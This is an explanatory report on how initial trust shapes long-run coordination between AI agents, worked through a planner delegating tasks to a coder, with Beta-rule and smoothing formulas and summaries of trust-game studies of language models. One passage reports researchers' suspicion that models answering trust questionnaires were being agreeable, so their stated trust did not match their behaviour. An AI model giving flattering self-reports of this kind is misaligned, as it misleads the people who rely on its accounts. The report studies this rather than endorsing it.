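# Path dependence in trust among AI agents: how initial trust shapes long-run coordination

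## Trust between agents and what path dependence means

Trust between AI agents is one agent's willingness to rely on another's work at some risk to the result. Agents that share a job start with some level of trust before they have seen much of each other's work, and they revise it as results come in. Trust is path dependent when the starting level keeps affecting how well the agents work together, however long they continue. In other settings, the starting level stops mattering after a few dozen tasks.

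Consider a planning agent that splits a software project into tasks and hands them one by one to a coding agent, which gets a task right with probability p. The planner can accept the coder's work unchecked. An error that slips through costs the project 5, so the expected loss is 5(1 − p). It can check the work first, at a cost of 1, and redo the task for 2 if the check turns up an error, which makes an expected cost of 1 + 2(1 − p). Or it can leave the coder out and do the task itself, which always costs 2. (The units could be minutes or money. The coder's own time is free here and a check never misses an error, two simplifications that keep the arithmetic short.)

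Checking has a lower expected loss than doing the task alone when 1 + 2(1 − p) < 2, or p > 1/2. Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when 5(1 − p) < 1 + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 3(1 − p) < 1, or p > 2/3. The planner should therefore do the work itself when p is below 1/2, check when p is between 1/2 and 2/3, and accept when p is 2/3 or higher.

| Coder's success rate p | Accept unchecked | Check, redo if wrong | Do it alone | Cheapest option |
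|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Do it alone |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Check |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Accept |

The planner does not know p, so it acts on its *trust estimate*, the probability it assigns to the coder getting the next task right. It picks an option by comparing this estimate with 1/2 and 2/3, but the project's outcome depends on the true p. *Initial trust* is the estimate before the planner has dealt with the coder, together with how firmly the planner holds it. An estimate of 0.6 based on a guess will move much further after one failure than one based on a thousand test results.

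*Trust* is the planner's reliance on the coder, as shown by what the planner does, not what it writes about the coder. The planner shows no trust if it works alone, some if it delegates and checks the result, and the most if it accepts the result unchecked. *Trustworthiness* is how reliably the coder does what the planner relies on it to do, which is p in the example.

Trust is *calibrated* when an agent's reliance on its partner fits the partner's reliability and the losses from checking and from errors. The agent's estimate of that reliability doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the coder's true rate is 0.9. A planner that estimates 0.7 still accepts the work, which is the option with the lowest loss, so its wrong estimate does no harm. A planner that estimates 0.6 checks everything and loses 1.2 per task instead of 0.5, and one that estimates 0.4 works alone and loses 2. Both *under-trust*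 the coder. A planner *over-trusts* if it estimates 0.8 for a coder whose true rate is 0.4. It accepts the work and loses 3 per task, when it would have lost only 2 by doing the job itself.

*Coordination quality* is the joint result, net of checking, errors and missed cooperation, compared with the best the agents could obtain. In the example, it is measured by how far the loss per task exceeds that of the best option. With the 0.9 coder, this excess is 0.7 for needless checking and 1.5 for working alone. The larger excess is also harder to notice, because a planner that never delegates has no coder errors on its record. A low joint result is not evidence of poor coordination. With a 0.4 coder, the smallest possible loss is 2 per task, so a planner that loses 2 cannot do better.

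### Where the subject comes from

In computer science the question goes back to the 1990s. Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling treated trust as something a program could compute. Researchers on multi-agent systems (programs that act on their own and deal with one another) then designed many formulas for it, often with online markets in mind. One common approach defined trust as a subjective probability that another party will do a particular thing, which is the trust estimate in the example. The formulas drew on an agent's own dealings with a partner and on reports from other agents. Meanwhile, economists had begun to measure trust between people in games played for money. Since about 2023, developers have assembled teams of language-model agents with frameworks such as AutoGen and CAMEL. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach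 and colleagues, 2025) describes one motive, which is that a single agent can hold only a limited amount of text in view and so tends to fail at long jobs. These teams usually have no trust formula to inspect, so researchers have to infer trust from behaviour, as economists do with people.

Economists usually study trust with the trust game, also known as the investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995 in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*. One player, the trustor, receives a sum of money and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, by three in the original version, and the trustee may return any amount. Suppose the trustor has 10 and sends all of it. The trustee now holds 30, and if it returns half, each ends with 15. But a trustee that cares only about money and will never meet the trustor again returns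 nothing. A trustor that foresees this sends nothing, and the pair forgo a gain of 20. Economists use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness. But the amount sent also partly reflects generosity, since people sometimes send money even when the rules forbid the trustee to return any, as Buyl and colleagues note.

Asking agents whether they trust each other is easier than running a game, but the answers may mislead. Buyl and colleagues tried to build trust between two copies of the same model through friendly conversation, a prewritten exchange, or an instruction that described an existing relationship. They then compared the models' answers to a psychological trust questionnaire with their investments and with how easily the other copy could persuade them. The questionnaire scores had either little correlation with the behavioural measures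 or a strongly negative one. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models were being agreeable when they reported trust. The three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, so the exact correlations may not carry over to current ones. Still, the result is reason enough to define trust by what an agent does.

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and some tools, carries out the actions the model chooses, and feeds the results back to it as text. Using the model does not ordinarily change it, so information from one task carries over to the next only if the program includes a record or summary of the earlier task in the model's input at the start of the new one.

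*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much agents spend on checking one another. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows only its own part. An agent can spend a coin to check another's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits, the game eliminates one agent at random. A low rate of checking could mean trust or carelessness. Models also differ widely in how often they check, averaging from 1.9 to 6.2 checks a game with no history to go on. Chen therefore compared each model with a *memoryless baseline*, the same model with the same instructions but no summary of earlier games, and counted only departures from that baseline as trust or distrust.

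The same experiment gives some idea of the harm under-trust can do. Across the conditions in which one teammate sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two smaller models, made 5.6 checks a game, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5.1. Gemini's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. The size of that gap may not carry over to other settings, because Chen built a game in which waiting kills agents, and describes the scores as specific to its payoffs. A model that checks often might do well where errors do much more harm than delay.

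### What makes trust path dependent

Imagine running the planner and the coder many times from a low initial estimate and many times from a high one, with the same p, the same costs and the same way of revising the estimate. If the long-run shares of accepting, checking and working alone differ between the two sets of runs, trust is *path dependent*. In symbols, let xₜ be the planner's choice on task t and q₀ its initial estimate. Trust depends on its starting point if, for some choice a and two starting values q and q′,

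lim P(xₜ = a | q₀ = q) ≠ lim P(xₜ = a | q₀ = q′) as t → ∞.

To ask about early events instead, one fixes the starting estimate and conditions on the results of the first few tasks. (Where the choices never settle into stable frequencies from task to task, the long-run average share takes the place of the limit.)

This definition concerns long-run behaviour. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes *outcome dependence*, where what happens now depends on what happened before, from *equilibrium dependence*, where the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. He complains that people often offer evidence of the first as proof of the second. Two urns illustrate the difference. Each starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another. In the Polya urn, the added ball is the same colour as the one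 drawn. Drawing maroon first raises the chance of maroon on the second draw from 1/2 to 2/3, and the maroon share can eventually settle anywhere, such as 63% in one run and 80% in another. In the balancing urn, the added ball is the opposite colour. Early draws still change the odds of the next few, but the share always returns to one half. A planner that divides tasks between two equally good coders in proportion to the work each has already had behaves like the Polya urn. A planner that favours whichever coder has had less work behaves like the balancing urn.

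This report uses "path dependence" to mean what Page calls equilibrium dependence. Page reserves the word "path" for processes in which the order of events matters as well as their number. The Polya urn is not path dependent in his sense, because only the count of each colour affects the next draw. With trust, the order often does matter. Two failures followed by eight successes may leave a planner with a quite different level of trust than eight successes followed by two failures, if the early failures stop it from delegating at all.

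The ergodic theorem gives conditions under which a process has no path dependence. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other, then it has only one long-run distribution, and the starting state cannot affect it. Page remarks that this sets a high bar for anyone who claims that history matters in the long run. Trust can fail the last condition, for example when a planner's estimate drops below 1/2 and it never sees the coder's work again. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path dependence by this kind of failure, as a property of processes "unable to shake free of their history". His simplest case is a process with two regions that it can enter but never leave. If the process starts inside one of them, it stays there. If it starts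 outside both, chance events determine which region it enters, and the starting point can change the odds.

So a partnership can succeed after a low initial estimate or fail after a high one. Path dependence also does not imply a bad result, a confusion that David was careful to correct. A planner may have settled permanently on accepting a 0.9 coder's work because of a lucky start, but accepting that work is still the right decision.

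A model that carries nothing from one game to the next, like Chen's baseline, cannot show path dependence across games, because every game starts from the same state. For language-model agents, path dependence across games therefore depends heavily on what goes into the summary.

### Slow fading, different conditions and hysteresis

The effect of initial trust can fade so slowly that it looks permanent. Suppose two planners start with trust estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 for the same coder, must delegate every task to it, and see every result. If each new estimate gives 5% weight to the latest result and 95% to the previous estimate, the gap between the planners shrinks by 5% per task, from 0.40 at the start to about 0.24 after ten tasks and about 0.002 after a hundred. Someone who watched only the first ten tasks would correctly report a strong effect of initial trust, but might wrongly conclude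 that it was permanent. Chen's runs with a failing teammate lasted eleven games. Most models were checking less by the end, but still more than with a teammate that never failed, which fits slow fading and path dependence equally well. The distinction matters little for a project of ten tasks, but it matters for agents that will work together for months and for anyone deciding whether to intervene or wait.

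Lasting differences can also come from different partners or payoffs. Suppose two planners both know that their coder's success rate is 0.7. One builds internal tools, where an unchecked error means a loss of 5. It accepts the work without checking because the expected loss is 1.5, compared with 1.6 for checking. The other builds payment software, where an unchecked error means a loss of 10. It checks the work because the expected loss from accepting it is 3.0, while checking still loses only 1.6. The planners will differ for as long as their projects last, but their histories don't cause the difference. If the payments planner moved to internal tools, it would accept work from the next task on. The definition of path dependence excludes such cases because it requires the later conditions to be the same. Records from working teams seldom meet that requirement. Experimenters get closer to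 it by scripting the partner, as Chen did with one of the four agents.

Trust shows *hysteresis* if removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state, or restores it by a slower route. The word comes from an 1885 paper on magnetism by the physicist James Ewing. The textbook example is a switch with two trigger points, such as the relay Morris describes in *What is Hysteresis?* The relay turns on when its input rises above an upper level and turns off only when the input falls below a lower one. Between those levels, it can be on or off, depending on its past input. Thermostats work this way so that they do not switch on and off repeatedly when the temperature hovers around the setting. Morris excludes a system that only repeats its input one step late, because a delay alone is not hysteresis.

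Now suppose the planner gets the coder's success rate from a weekly test, stops delegating when the rate falls below 0.5, and resumes only when it rises above 0.7. The coder starts at 0.65, and the planner delegates to it and checks its work. A faulty update then lowers the rate to 0.45, so the planner stops delegating. The developers withdraw the update and the rate returns to 0.65, but the planner keeps working alone because the rate is still below 0.7. Working alone costs 2 per task, while delegating with checks would cost 1.7.

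This planner's trust is path dependent too, since a planner that never saw the bad week would still be delegating to the same coder. *Path Dependency* (Setterfield, 2015) treats hysteresis as one kind of path dependency, alongside lock-in and cumulative causation. But trust can show hysteresis without being path dependent if it returns fully, only more slowly than it was lost. For example, a planner might stop accepting unchecked work after one failure and start again after ten successes. It makes some unnecessary checks in between, but its long-run behaviour is the same as if the failure had never happened.

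## Where initial trust comes from and how outcomes revise it

Before the first task, the planner has seen none of the coder's work, so its initial trust estimate must come from other sources. A designer may have set a default, or the planner may judge the coder by its resemblance to agents it already knows. If the planner runs on a language model, it has some expectation from training of how partners behave, which its instructions and earlier conversation can raise or lower. Reports from other agents are another source, covered in a later section. The planner then revises its estimate after each result, and how quickly the initial estimate loses influence depends on the rule it uses to update.

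### Defaults, level and firmness

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for online markets that starts every stranger at a neutral 0.5 and then counts successes and failures. In the general form of this *Beta rule*, the planner begins as if it had already seen the coder succeed a times and fail b times. After s successes in n real trials, its estimate is

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

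The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of curves that show how likely each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Jøsang and Ismail set both a and b to 1, so every success rate is equally likely at the start. Seven successes and one failure then give (1 + 7)/(2 + 8) = 0.8. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) also gives the rule for other values of a and b. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the coder has the same unknown chance of success on every task and one result does not affect the next.

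The *level* of initial trust is a/(a + b), the estimate before any results. Its *firmness* is a + b, the number of results that the starting belief counts as. An estimate of 0.6 might be a guess with the weight of two results (a = 1.2, b = 0.8) or come from a thousand test results (a = 600, b = 400). If the coder fails its first task, the guess drops to 1.2/3 = 0.40, but the tested estimate only drops to 600/1001 ≈ 0.599. Under the costs in the earlier example, a planner that started with the guess stops delegating, because 0.40 is below 1/2, while one that started with the tested estimate keeps delegating and checking.

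How firm a starting belief should be depends on how much coders differ from one another. If the success rates of comparable coders average m, with a standard deviation of σ, the matching Beta distribution has

a + b = m(1 − m)/σ² − 1.

For coders that average 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a firmness of 15, and one of 0.2 gives only 3. The planner can predict little about the next coder from the average of a very mixed group.

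### Resemblance to known partners

Giving every new partner the same default trust ignores everything the planner can see about that partner. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) had agents learn from past partners how visible features related to behaviour, then apply these stereotypes to partners they had never met. An agent can learn a stereotype by training a decision tree (a series of questions about features that ends in a prediction) on its past interactions.

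In *StereoTrust*, the method in *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), an agent judges a stranger by pooling its experience with every group the stranger belongs to. Suppose a planner knows which language model a new coder runs on and which company supplies it. The planner has seen 34 successes in 40 tasks from coders running on the same model, and 5 successes in 10 tasks from other coders by the same supplier. If it simply adds both sets of counts to a neutral start of 1 success in 2 tasks, its initial trust in the new coder is (1 + 39)/(2 + 50) = 0.77.

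That seems a reasonable level, but a firmness of 52 would be far too high, because other coders did all 50 of those tasks. Player and Griffiths, in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Trust and Stereotype Assessment*, separate level from firmness. In their version of Jøsang and Ismail's rule, the stereotype supplies only a level c, which is 0.5 if the agent has no stereotype to use. Their formula simplifies to (s + 2c)/(n + 2), so a stereotype always counts for two results, however many past partners it is based on. With c = 0.77, one failure lowers the estimate to 0.51 and a second lowers it to 0.39. A good stereotype therefore gets the new coder a first task, but two early failures are enough to make the planner stop using it.

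Stereotypes can also mislead when the stranger is unlike anyone the agent has dealt with. Player and Griffiths therefore have the agent sort its past partners into clusters by their features, and use the stereotype only if the stranger fits one of the clusters. Otherwise, the agent compares the stranger with itself and, if their features are similar, assumes they behave alike. In their simulations, this reduced the error in initial estimates and led agents to better partners. But they built the simulations so that some visible features were linked to behaviour. We therefore can't infer from the results whether a coder's supplier or underlying model is a useful guide to its reliability on a particular project.

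### What training leaves in a language model

A language model has no a and b to look up, so Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to recover something similar from models' predictions in the trust game. They showed a model five past exchanges in which senders had invested 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, the experimenter had tripled each amount, and the recipients had returned some of it. The model then predicted what fraction the next recipient would return. They used this prediction to generate five new exchanges at random, showed the model only those, and asked for another prediction. They repeated this process, which they call *iterated in-context learning*, for 30 rounds in each chain. For each of 20 models, they ran 270 chains, 30 from each of nine starting fractions between 0.1 and 0.9.

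The chain works because each round discards the earlier exchanges but keeps the model's own expectation. Yan and colleagues treat each dollar the recipient holds as a separate trial, so five exchanges make 75 trials. A learner that follows the Beta rule with a firmness of 17 therefore gives its own starting level a weight of 17/92, or 18%, in every round. After 20 rounds, less than 2% of the influence of the chain's starting fraction remains, and the average prediction is close to the learner's starting level. The models behaved much like this learner, and their chains typically settled within 20 rounds, wherever they had started.

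People in earlier trust games returned an average of 0.372 of what they received. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns, and the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two separate values. Even small differences in these predictions can matter because the experimenter triples the money, so a sender breaks even when the recipient returns a third. At the human average, the sender gets back $1.12 for each dollar, but an agent that predicted a return slightly less than a third would do better to keep its money.

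To test whether these expectations also guide behaviour, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the recipient after seeing a single past exchange. They used the Beta rule to predict its choices from three starting beliefs. The root-mean-square error was 0.119 with the belief elicited from GPT-4.1, 0.127 with the human distribution, and 0.161 with a uniform distribution. So the elicited belief predicts the model's choices, but barely better than the human distribution does.

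The method probably measures the level of trust better than its firmness. The prompt asks for a single prediction, and a learner that gives its average expectation, rather than a random draw from the rates it considers likely, will produce answers that bunch too tightly. If its real belief matched the human distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.114, the chain would show a standard deviation of only about 0.08, making the belief look firmer than it is.

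All 20 models received the same prompts, so the differences must come from the models themselves, and training is the likely source. The evidence for this is indirect, because Yan and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary any model's training. The prompt also describes an ordinary economics experiment, and a model may well expect something different of a coding agent.

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues changed the description of the sender and asked GPT-4.1 what the recipient would return. The average ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across senders that included a doctor, an AI and several public figures. A sender at the bottom of this range loses money on average, while one at the top gains about a third. For four senders the researchers invented, GPT-4.1 expected a return of 0.18 when the sender was neither warm nor competent, 0.20 when only competent, 0.35 when only warm,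 and 0.45 when both. A formula fitted to these four cases accounted for 81% of the variation among the other senders. These figures measure how GPT-4.1 expects someone to treat a sender, not how far it would trust that sender with its own money. They suggest that a label on one agent can change how a partner behaves towards it, as well as how far the partner relies on it.

### Instructions and earlier conversation

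Developers can also change a model's initial trust through the text they give it. Buyl and colleagues compared 24 ways of doing this in an experiment with two copies of the same model. In eight of them, the copies chatted for three turns, with the trustee instructed, for example, to be funny or to offer help. Six used a prewritten chat of the same length. Five used the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the top of a model's input, to tell the trustor about its relationship with the other copy, such as a long collaboration. The other five combined these system prompts with a generated chat. None of the 24 let the trustor see how well its partner worked.

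The trust questionnaire had 18 questions, and the 36 investment games had budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. In the persuasion tests, the trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer to a question. These tests used 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. The trustee's argument on each question was identical in all 24 variants, so any difference in how often the trustor was persuaded came from the surrounding text.

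The table shows the change in percentage points from the same model's score with no system prompt and no conversation. Each figure is an average over the three models and over the variants of that type. "Stated faith" is the part of the questionnaire about confidence in the partner's future behavior.

| How the researchers built trust | Stated faith | Share invested of $10 | Share invested of $100,000 | Persuaded on yes-or-no questions |
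|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated chat | +11 | +7 | −1 | +17 |
| Prewritten chat | +9 | +9 | −3 | +13 |
| System prompt | +3 | +11 | +8 | +12 |
| System prompt and generated chat | +10 | +8 | −5 | +21 |

A friendly chat made the models easier to persuade and raised the faith they reported, but only the system prompt on its own made them invest more when the budget was $100,000. With both the prompt and a chat, they invested less than with neither, even though this combination made them easiest to persuade. The drop in large investments was clearest in DeepSeek-V3, and Buyl and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the chat had begun to cause distrust.

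Which variants built the most trust depends on the measure. The 24 variants ranked in nearly the same order on the two persuasion tests, with a correlation of 0.88, and the three parts of the questionnaire also correlated fairly well with one another, at 0.34 to 0.64. But the correlations between questionnaire and investment ran from −0.54 to −0.04, and those between questionnaire and persuasion from −0.34 to 0.13. Even the two behavioural measures, investment and persuasion, had slightly negative correlations with each other, from −0.26 to −0.04. With only 24 variants, any correlation weaker than about 0.4 could easily be chance, so most of these figures are best treated as showing no relationship. An agent's investments are therefore a poor guide to whether it will accept a false claim, and a behavioural test has to measure the specific kind of reliance one cares about.

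Buyl and colleagues also conclude that models do not trust a partner more just because they know it is an AI. Their scores only partly support this. A system prompt that told the trustor only that it was talking to another AI raised persuasion by about one point, but it raised investment by 12.5 points at $10 and 11.7 points at $1,000, more than most of the prompts that described a relationship did.

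Some of the variation in initial trust is unrelated to the partner. In Buyl and colleagues' comparison condition, which had no system prompt and no conversation, one of the three models invested 58% of a $10 budget, 42% of $1,000 and 33% of $100,000. The other two changed less and showed no steady decline. An agent can hold the same estimate of a partner at every budget and still risk a smaller share when it has more to lose. Each test took place in a single conversation, so the study doesn't show how long a friendly chat would outweigh a run of bad work.

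### How fast the starting point fades

With a formula, this is easy to calculate. The Beta rule can be rewritten as a weighted average of the starting level and the coder's observed success rate:

(a + s)/(a + b + n) = w × a/(a + b) + (1 − w) × s/n, where w = (a + b)/(a + b + n).

The weight w is how much the starting belief still counts in the current one. With a firmness of 10, w falls to one half after 10 trials and one tenth after 90. With a firmness of 1,000, w is still more than nine tenths after 90 trials.

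*Exponential smoothing* uses a fixed learning rate α, the share of each new estimate that comes from the latest outcome:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × result,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each trial multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − α, so after n trials the starting estimate has weight (1 − α)ⁿ. The earlier example in which each result had a weight of 5% used this rule with α = 0.05.

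Suppose an optimistic planner starts from Beta(8,2), a level of 0.8, and a pessimistic one from Beta(2,8), a level of 0.2. Both have a firmness of 10, and their levels are 0.60 apart. Both then see the same coder succeed in 81 of 90 trials. The optimist ends at (8 + 81)/100 = 0.89 and the pessimist at (2 + 81)/100 = 0.83, so the gap shrinks to 0.06, a tenth of its original size. If the planners instead use smoothing with α = 0.1, the same gap shrinks to 0.06 in 22 trials, because 0.60 × 0.9²² ≈ 0.06.

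| Trials seen | Gap under the Beta rule | Gap under smoothing, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 22 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0.06 | below 0.0001 |

The two rules give the first result almost the same weight, but the Beta rule gives each later result less. Under the Beta rule, the nth result has a weight of 1/(a + b + n), which here is 1/11 for the first result and 1/100 for the ninetieth. A smoothing planner gives every new result a weight of 1/10. Narrowing the gap to 0.01 takes 39 trials with smoothing and 590 with the Beta rule.

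The planners' choices can agree long before their estimates do. Suppose the coder attempts every task, and the planner learns afterwards whether the attempt was right, even if the planner did the task itself. With a 0.9 coder and average luck, the pessimist using the Beta rule works alone for 8 tasks, checks the coder's work for the next 12, and accepts it from then on. At that point its estimate is still 0.20 below the optimist's, but this no longer affects the project because both planners accept everything. Although the effect of the pessimistic start is temporary, it has by then added about 20 units of needless work and checking. A pessimist using smoothing starts to accept the coder's work after 11 tasks, which reduces the total to about 12.5 units.

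The drawback of fast fading is that the rule soon drops good evidence along with the starting belief. With a 0.9 coder, the smoothing estimate keeps varying around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 under the Beta rule after 90 trials. With a 0.7 coder, the standard deviation is about 0.10, so the estimate keeps crossing the line at 2/3, and the planner keeps switching between accepting and checking, although the coder has not changed.

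### When initial trust washes out

Coders sometimes change, for instance after an update, and old results may then mislead. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor, which multiplies the weight of all past results by a number such as 0.9 each time a new one comes in. ElSalamouny and colleagues show how much faster the estimate then responds to new results. After five successes and then one failure, the ordinary Beta rule with a neutral start gives 0.75, while adding a forgetting factor of 0.5 lowers the estimate to just under 0.5.

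The forgetting factor shrinks the weight of past results but leaves the starting a and b at full strength. With a factor of 0.9, the remembered results never count for more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 trials. (ElSalamouny and colleagues give eight, but their formula gives ten.) If the optimist and the pessimist both used this rule, their starting beliefs would always keep at least half the weight, and the two would stay at least 0.30 apart even if they saw the same million results. Shrinking a and b along with the results would remove the problem.

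A language-model agent could end up in the same position. Suppose its system prompt describes the coder as unreliable, and its memory holds only the last ten results. Older results drop out, but the description of the coder stays in the prompt for every task. One would have to measure how much weight a model gives to that description compared with ten good results.

Initial trust has no lasting effect if the planner sees results whatever it believes, the coder works equally well however the planner treats it, and the weight of the starting belief shrinks towards zero. Under the Beta rule, the estimate approaches the coder's true success rate p from any starting values of a and b above zero. Under smoothing, the estimate keeps moving, but the share of time it spends at each level in the long run doesn't depend on where it started. Neither case is path dependent, although initial trust does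 affect the early tasks, and firmness determines how many tasks it affects.

Under such a rule, initial trust has a lasting effect only if trust influences the process itself. The planner's trust does this by determining what evidence it sees. The calculations above let the pessimist see 90 results, but when a planner that starts at 0.2 can choose, it works alone from the first task and sees none of the 81 successes. Player and Griffiths describe a similar trap in the choice of partners. Once an agent finds a partner that does better than the default for strangers, it keeps returning to that partner and never learns about the others, some of which may be better.

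An agent's trust can also change how its partner behaves. Şensoy (2014) studied stereotypes in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One player's bias can give the other a reason to defect. Even when only one of them holds a stereotype, it can determine the level at which their trust in each other settles.

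Finally, trust can affect how the planner reads a result. The starting estimate matters for much longer if the planner discounts results that contradict its current view of the coder. If it instead gives failures more weight than successes by the same amount at every level of trust, its estimate ends up too low wherever it starts, but the effect of the starting point still fades. Suppose the planner uses a learning rate of 0.1 for results that fit its view and 0.02 for results that don't, where successes fit an estimate above 1/2 and failures fit one below. With a coder that succeeds 60% of the time, a planner that starts high will hover around 0.88, and one that starts low will hover around 0.23. The two could watch the same coder for thousands of tasks and still disagree, because the one that started low would need about 22 successes in a row to get from 0.23 to above 1/2.

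## How an agent's trust decides what it learns about a partner

A planner that does a task itself rarely finds out how well the coder would have done it. So if a planner doesn't delegate because it has a low estimate of the coder's ability, it rarely gets the evidence that could correct that estimate.

### Under-trust and the hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the *hot stove effect* after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and then won't sit on a cold one either. An agent that overrates an option keeps choosing it, and disappointing results lower its estimate. An agent that underrates an option avoids it and gets no more results, so its estimate stays too low. Agents therefore end up too pessimistic on average, even if each of them reads every result correctly.

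Suppose a coder with p = 0.9 meets a planner whose estimate of p is 0.6, and the planner later finds out whether any work it accepted unchecked was right. Because 0.6 lies between the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3, the planner delegates the first task and checks it. If its estimate is the guess from the earlier example, Beta(1.2, 0.8), a failure on that task makes it stop delegating. It then does every later task alone, at a cost of 2 per task instead of 0.5, and never learns that the coder is right nine times out of ten. This happens in 10% of runs.

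A later run of bad luck can have the same effect. This planner stops delegating as soon as the coder's failures outnumber its successes. If the coder's success rate p is above one half, the chance that this ever happens is (1 − p)/p, a standard result for random walks. Here p is 0.9, so the chance is about 11%, and failure on the first task accounts for 10 of those 11 percentage points.

A planner that starts from Beta(3, 2) has the same estimate of 0.6 but holds it more firmly. One failure lowers it to exactly 0.5, where checking and working alone are equally good. If the planner keeps delegating in a tie, the partnership ends only when failures outnumber successes by two. This happens in the first two attempts in 1% of runs, and at any point in (1/9)², or 1.2%, of runs. If the planner saw every result, firmness would only affect how long the starting estimate lasted. Here the planner sees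 no results after it stops delegating, so firmness also reduces the chance of permanently losing the partner by a factor of nine.

But the firmer planner is slower to drop a bad coder. With a coder that succeeds 40% of the time, the first planner delegates five tasks on average before it stops, and the firmer one delegates ten. Denrell and March describe the general trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning protects good options from early bad luck but makes an agent more likely to persist with poor ones.

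### Delegating less is enough

A planner with a low estimate of a partner may give it less work without stopping altogether. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that giving it less work is enough to produce the same pessimism.

Suppose a planner gives two trial tasks to a coder that succeeds on each task with probability 0.9. The planner hands over ten more tasks if both trials succeed, but only one more if either fails. It sees every result and then takes the plain average of them all.

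| Trial results | Chance | Tasks seen in total | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 12 | (2 + 9)/12 = 0.92 |
| One succeeds | 18% | 3 | (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63 |
| Neither succeeds | 1% | 3 | (0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.30 |

Across all runs, the expected average is 0.86, below the coder's true rate of 0.90. It would be exactly 0.90 if the number of further tasks were fixed. The average is too low because a lucky trial is followed by ten new results, which dilute it, while an unlucky trial is followed by only one and keeps two thirds of the weight.

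The general argument has three steps. Let u be the true average, x the average of the first k results, and n(x) the number of results the agent collects afterwards.

1. The later results average u whatever happened in the trial, so the expected final average, given x, is u + (x − u) × k/(k + n(x)). The fraction k/(k + n(x)) is the weight of the trial.
2. The trial is right on average, so x − u averages zero. The expected error of the final average is therefore the covariance between x and the trial's weight, which measures whether the two tend to rise and fall together.
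3. If the agent collects more results after a good trial, the weight falls as x rises. The covariance is negative, and the final average is too low on average. If the agent collects fewer results after a good trial, the sign reverses and the average is too high.

The argument needs no particular distribution of results. For results that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, Denrell also gives the size of the bias. If the agent collects h more results after a trial average above zero and l more after one below zero, the expected final average is

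−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)).

With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, the bias is −0.141, and a little over 58% of agents end with an average below zero. The bias grows as results get noisier. A similar proof covers exponential smoothing if the agent's first belief is right on average.

This effect is weaker than lock-in. A planner that takes plain averages and never stops delegating will eventually collect enough results to remove the bias. With smoothing, the bias can last if the planner delegates fewer tasks per week when its estimate is low, because the estimate then rises more slowly than it falls. But every planner that uses this rule ends up with the same bias, wherever it started. Path dependence requires the evidence to stop arriving, or to slow so quickly that the total stays limited.

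A planner that uses Bayes' theorem revises its belief less when it has fewer results, but Denrell shows that this only partly avoids the problem. If partners differ in quality and the learner knows the group's average and spread, its expected belief after the next result always equals its current belief, however it decides how much to sample. Beliefs across all learners therefore still average out to the group's true average.

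Most of the learners still end up below that average. In Denrell's simulations, learners sampled two results, then ten more if their belief was above the average or one more if it was below. When the noise had the same variance as the real differences between partners, 53.4% of learners finished below the average. When its variance was five times as large, 57.7% did. Low beliefs stay close to the average because they rest on few results. High beliefs rest on many results and can move further from the average, so it takes fewer of them to balance the low ones. A majority of pessimistic agents therefore doesn't prove that any of them reasons badly.

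### Over-trust when errors stay hidden

So far, we have assumed that the planner finds out whether the work it accepted was right. But a faulty function may go unnoticed for months, or cause a failure elsewhere that nobody traces back to the coder. The project still loses 5, but the planner learns nothing about the coder from the loss, so it can only get evidence by checking the work.

| Planner's choice | If errors surface | If errors stay hidden |
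|---|---|---|
| Work alone | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |
| Delegate and check | Sees the result | Sees the result |
| Accept unchecked | Sees the result | Learns nothing |

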